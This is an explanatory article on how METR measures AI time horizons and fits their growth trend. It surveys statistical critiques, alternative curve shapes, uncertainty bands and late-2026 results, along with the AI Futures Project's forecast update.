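METR builds the chart in two stages, the first of which gives each model a horizon. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals are timed on the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

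Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6. The fitted curve gives the model a 95% chance of success on a five-minute task, 81% on a one-hour task and 66% on a four-hour task.

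In the second stage, METR fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, as with the eight yearly values. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The first stage does not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

### Three different bands

In December 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with 95% limits of 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets these limits by *bootstrapping*: it randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts thousands of times and refits the curve each time. The interval shows how far the estimate could move with a different set of similar tasks. It can't be used to predict which tasks the model will complete, since Opus 4.5 fails some ten-minute tasks and completes some ten-hour ones.

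Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote on METR's site in January 2026 that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Later that month METR (2026) enlarged the task suite, which cut the model's upper limit from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR also publishes an interval for the doubling time. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* gives METR's February 2026 estimate for models released from 2023 on as 122.6 days, with limits of 99.6 and 149.1 days. These limits differ by a factor of 1.5, while those for Opus 4.5's time horizon differ by a factor of 11. The horizons in the chart span several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two in one of them barely changes the slope of the trend line. Many errors also affect all models alike, because the models attempt the same tasks, and an error that doubles every horizon raises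 the line without changing its slope.

METR does not publish a prediction band for models that have yet to come out. The size of the noise around the trend is missing, so the band can only be calculated approximately. Jonas Moss reanalysed the same data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This is equivalent to 2.8 doublings a year, plus or minus about 0.45. The error in the trend grows with distance from September 2024, the average release date.

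Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex give a rough estimate of the noise. METR added both to its chart on the same day in February 2026, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about twice as long. Two independent values one doubling apart suggest a noise standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. A single pair is weak evidence, and record-setting models may scatter less, so the table also shows results for 0.5 doublings. Each cell gives the factor by which the 95% limits lie above and below the central forecast, ignoring the small uncertainty about the trend's level.

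| Release date | Trend | Next model, noise of 0.5 | Next model, noise of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| December 2026 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| September 2028 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours, up from 5. The trend predicted a rise of about 0.6 doublings, and the actual rise was 1.3. But the difference between two noisy values has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 doublings, so the excess is no more than one standard deviation. On its own, the jump is not evidence that growth had sped up.

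The noise is also growing, because the task suite has few long tasks to constrain the curve. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A band calculated from the scatter of earlier models would be too narrow for later ones.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If her uncertainty was normal on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation was 0.84 doublings and the 95% limits were about 8 and 75 hours. Each limit differs from the median by a factor of 3.1, close to the December 2026 row of the table. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

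### How modelling choices move the estimates

The bootstrap allows for a different sample of tasks but assumes that the curve and the human times are right. Alexander Barry, a statistician, tested those assumptions in a March 2026 note for METR. Shortly before, METR had removed a penalty term that had mistakenly made all its fitted curves slightly too shallow. This correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

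The curve's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit can only account for the failures by making the whole curve shallower. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

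The human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, he added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and he could not rule out any reduction in the horizons from 0% to 60%.

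| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | about 12 hours |
| Human task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Barry notes that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside the confidence interval, and he considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But nearly all the changes he tried lower the estimate, with the last row almost at the lower limit of 5.3 hours, and a confidence interval does not correct for several errors in the same direction.

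Whether such errors bend the trend depends on which models they affect. The noise adjustment made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, so it lowers only the newest points and would flatten the line slightly. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through both stages in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested bias is that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short by an amount that grows with difficulty, and the doubling time would be wrong.

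Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, and instead fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

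They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled it, the result almost matched METR's chart. But they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks. A straight-line extrapolation of the horizon assumes that this will not happen.

### Four shapes that fit the same data

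Moss used a Bayesian *item-response* model, the kind examiners use to score tests, to examine which trend shapes the METR data support. The model estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task almost five times as long.

Moss then fitted four shapes to the AI models' abilities over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, and their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points. The data ended with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The forecasts differ greatly:

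| Shape of trend | 95% interval for reaching one month | 95% interval for reaching 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| S-curve | almost never reaches it | almost never reaches it |

These are credible intervals for the date when the *trend* crosses a threshold. Uncertainty in the doubling time is enough to account for the full widths in the straight-line row, without any contribution from noise. Moss's model does let AI models released on the same date differ in ability, so an unusually strong one could cross a threshold before the trend does.

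Each interval is also calculated as if its own shape were right, so it leaves out uncertainty about the shape. The rule for combining models, which Draper applied to oil prices, can measure that uncertainty. The three shapes that reach 125 years have central dates of July 2032, December 2029 and June 2030. If a forecaster weights them equally, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 17 months, compared with 7 months for the straight line alone. Differences between the shapes account for about 60% of the variance. Giving a quarter of the weight to the S-curve would add nearly a one-in-four chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

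Moss also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it. Moss writes that the choice between curve shapes depends mainly on one's priors.

Moss says the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as known exactly. Moss had only the average time for each task and suggested treating the true times as additional unknowns. Moss also did not test how sensitive the results were to the priors, and let AI coding assistants choose them. Korenblit, a data science student, later added a layer for the error in human times and found that a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution fitted the errors far better than the alternatives Moss had considered.

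#### METR's replies

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss refitted all four shapes to the longer record and again found that they fit about equally well. The longer record has a visible kink where growth speeds up, and no single smooth curve follows it closely.

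The larger disagreement was over the 80% horizon, which Moss calculated in two ways. The "typical" horizon is based on a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon on a task of that length picked at random. The difference is similar to that between a trend and a single observation. The two horizons agree at 50% success, but at 80% the occasional very hard task lowers the marginal one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes.

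Moss first wrote that METR had calculated the typical version and overstated what models could do. METR's researchers answered that their curve is closer to the marginal version, because it uses results from all tasks of a given length, easy or hard. Moss withdrew the claim about what METR had computed, but not the claim that its method fails to average properly over the differences between tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because he had handled tasks with estimated lengths separately. The two models used nearly the same data, but their 80% horizons differed by a factor of more than ten, mostly because they counted different things as noise.

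### Priors on the shape of growth

The case for faster-than-exponential growth is largely conceptual. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, allows for this in its forecasting model with a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Kwa notes that changing this parameter can move the model's date for the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

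A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, the next doubling takes 4 months, and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before. Reaching 125 years of human work, at 167 working hours a month, takes a little over 14 doublings.

| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | Time to reach 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer than the last | 12.6 months | 81 months |
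| The same time | 12.0 months | 57 months |
| 5% less than the last | 11.4 months | 42 months |
| 10% less than the last | 10.8 months | 31 months |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are less than two months apart, which is less than half a doubling. Measurement error for a single model is typically a factor of two either way, so a year of results can barely distinguish the two cases, even though their final dates differ by more than four years. As with the prior on curvature for the eight yearly values, a modest allowance for curvature largely determines the forecast at long lead times. In the last row, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

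The case for a plain exponential is that it fitted past data much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend when METR compared the three on models released from 2019 to March 2025. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, so this result counts against the simplest form of accelerating growth over that period, but less against mild acceleration later. Kwa put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, and the figure for 2023 onwards was about four months. Someone with a strong prior for exponential growth would read the shorter doubling time as a one-time change of slope, perhaps from new training methods, while someone who expects acceleration would read it as the start of that acceleration.

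Even the apparent acceleration in 2025 is uncertain. Kwa, citing his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating those times would distort it.

Other forecasters expect growth to level off. METR argues against fitting an S-curve because its early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Moss's S-curve, for example, fitted the data to December 2025 as well as the other shapes, but its ceiling was so low that it almost never reached a horizon of one month. METR also says there has been no sign of growth slowing.

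### Results up to December 2026

The newest models became too capable for the task suite to measure reliably before their results could settle the question. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On November 20 METR published new measurements on longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a news report, Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have horizons of about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

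These results are evidence against an S-curve that was already flattening at the end of 2025. GPT-5.2's horizon was then about six and a half hours, so the rise to 40 hours was about 2.6 doublings in less than a year. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible, since it would look like an exponential for now.

These results do not show whether growth is exponential or accelerating. A doubling time of 3.6 months is inside METR's earlier interval for the trend, about 3.3 to 4.9 months, and just outside Moss's. It could come from steady exponential growth slightly faster than the central estimate or from mild acceleration, and the change of tasks adds an error of unknown size. A working week is about the upper end of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range, so her forecast was low, but the outcome was well within the 95% limits that her range implied.

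No band around this trend accounts for the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam analyzed internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI and estimated the 80% success horizon on employees' real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, so models may do much worse on work that lacks those features.

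The AI Futures Project's forecasts missed more clearly on a related quantity, how much AI speeds up AI progress. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The project's forecasts from less than three months earlier had put the chance of reaching that level by November at 4% at most, even under the most aggressive assumptions.

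The group then updated its model by *filtering*: it kept the old probability distributions for the model's parameters, simulated many futures, and discarded those that did not match the new estimate. This is Bayesian updating with the old distributions as the prior. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones. Simpler extrapolations that leave out the growing effect of automation gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

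The filtered forecast depends on the part of the old prior that came closest to being right, which held less than 4% of its probability. It also depends on which observations the group used. When the group also required the futures to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast became slower, because this implied less rapid growth since then. Filtering also cannot correct an error in the model's form. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but reached no strong conclusion about why the model had been wrong.
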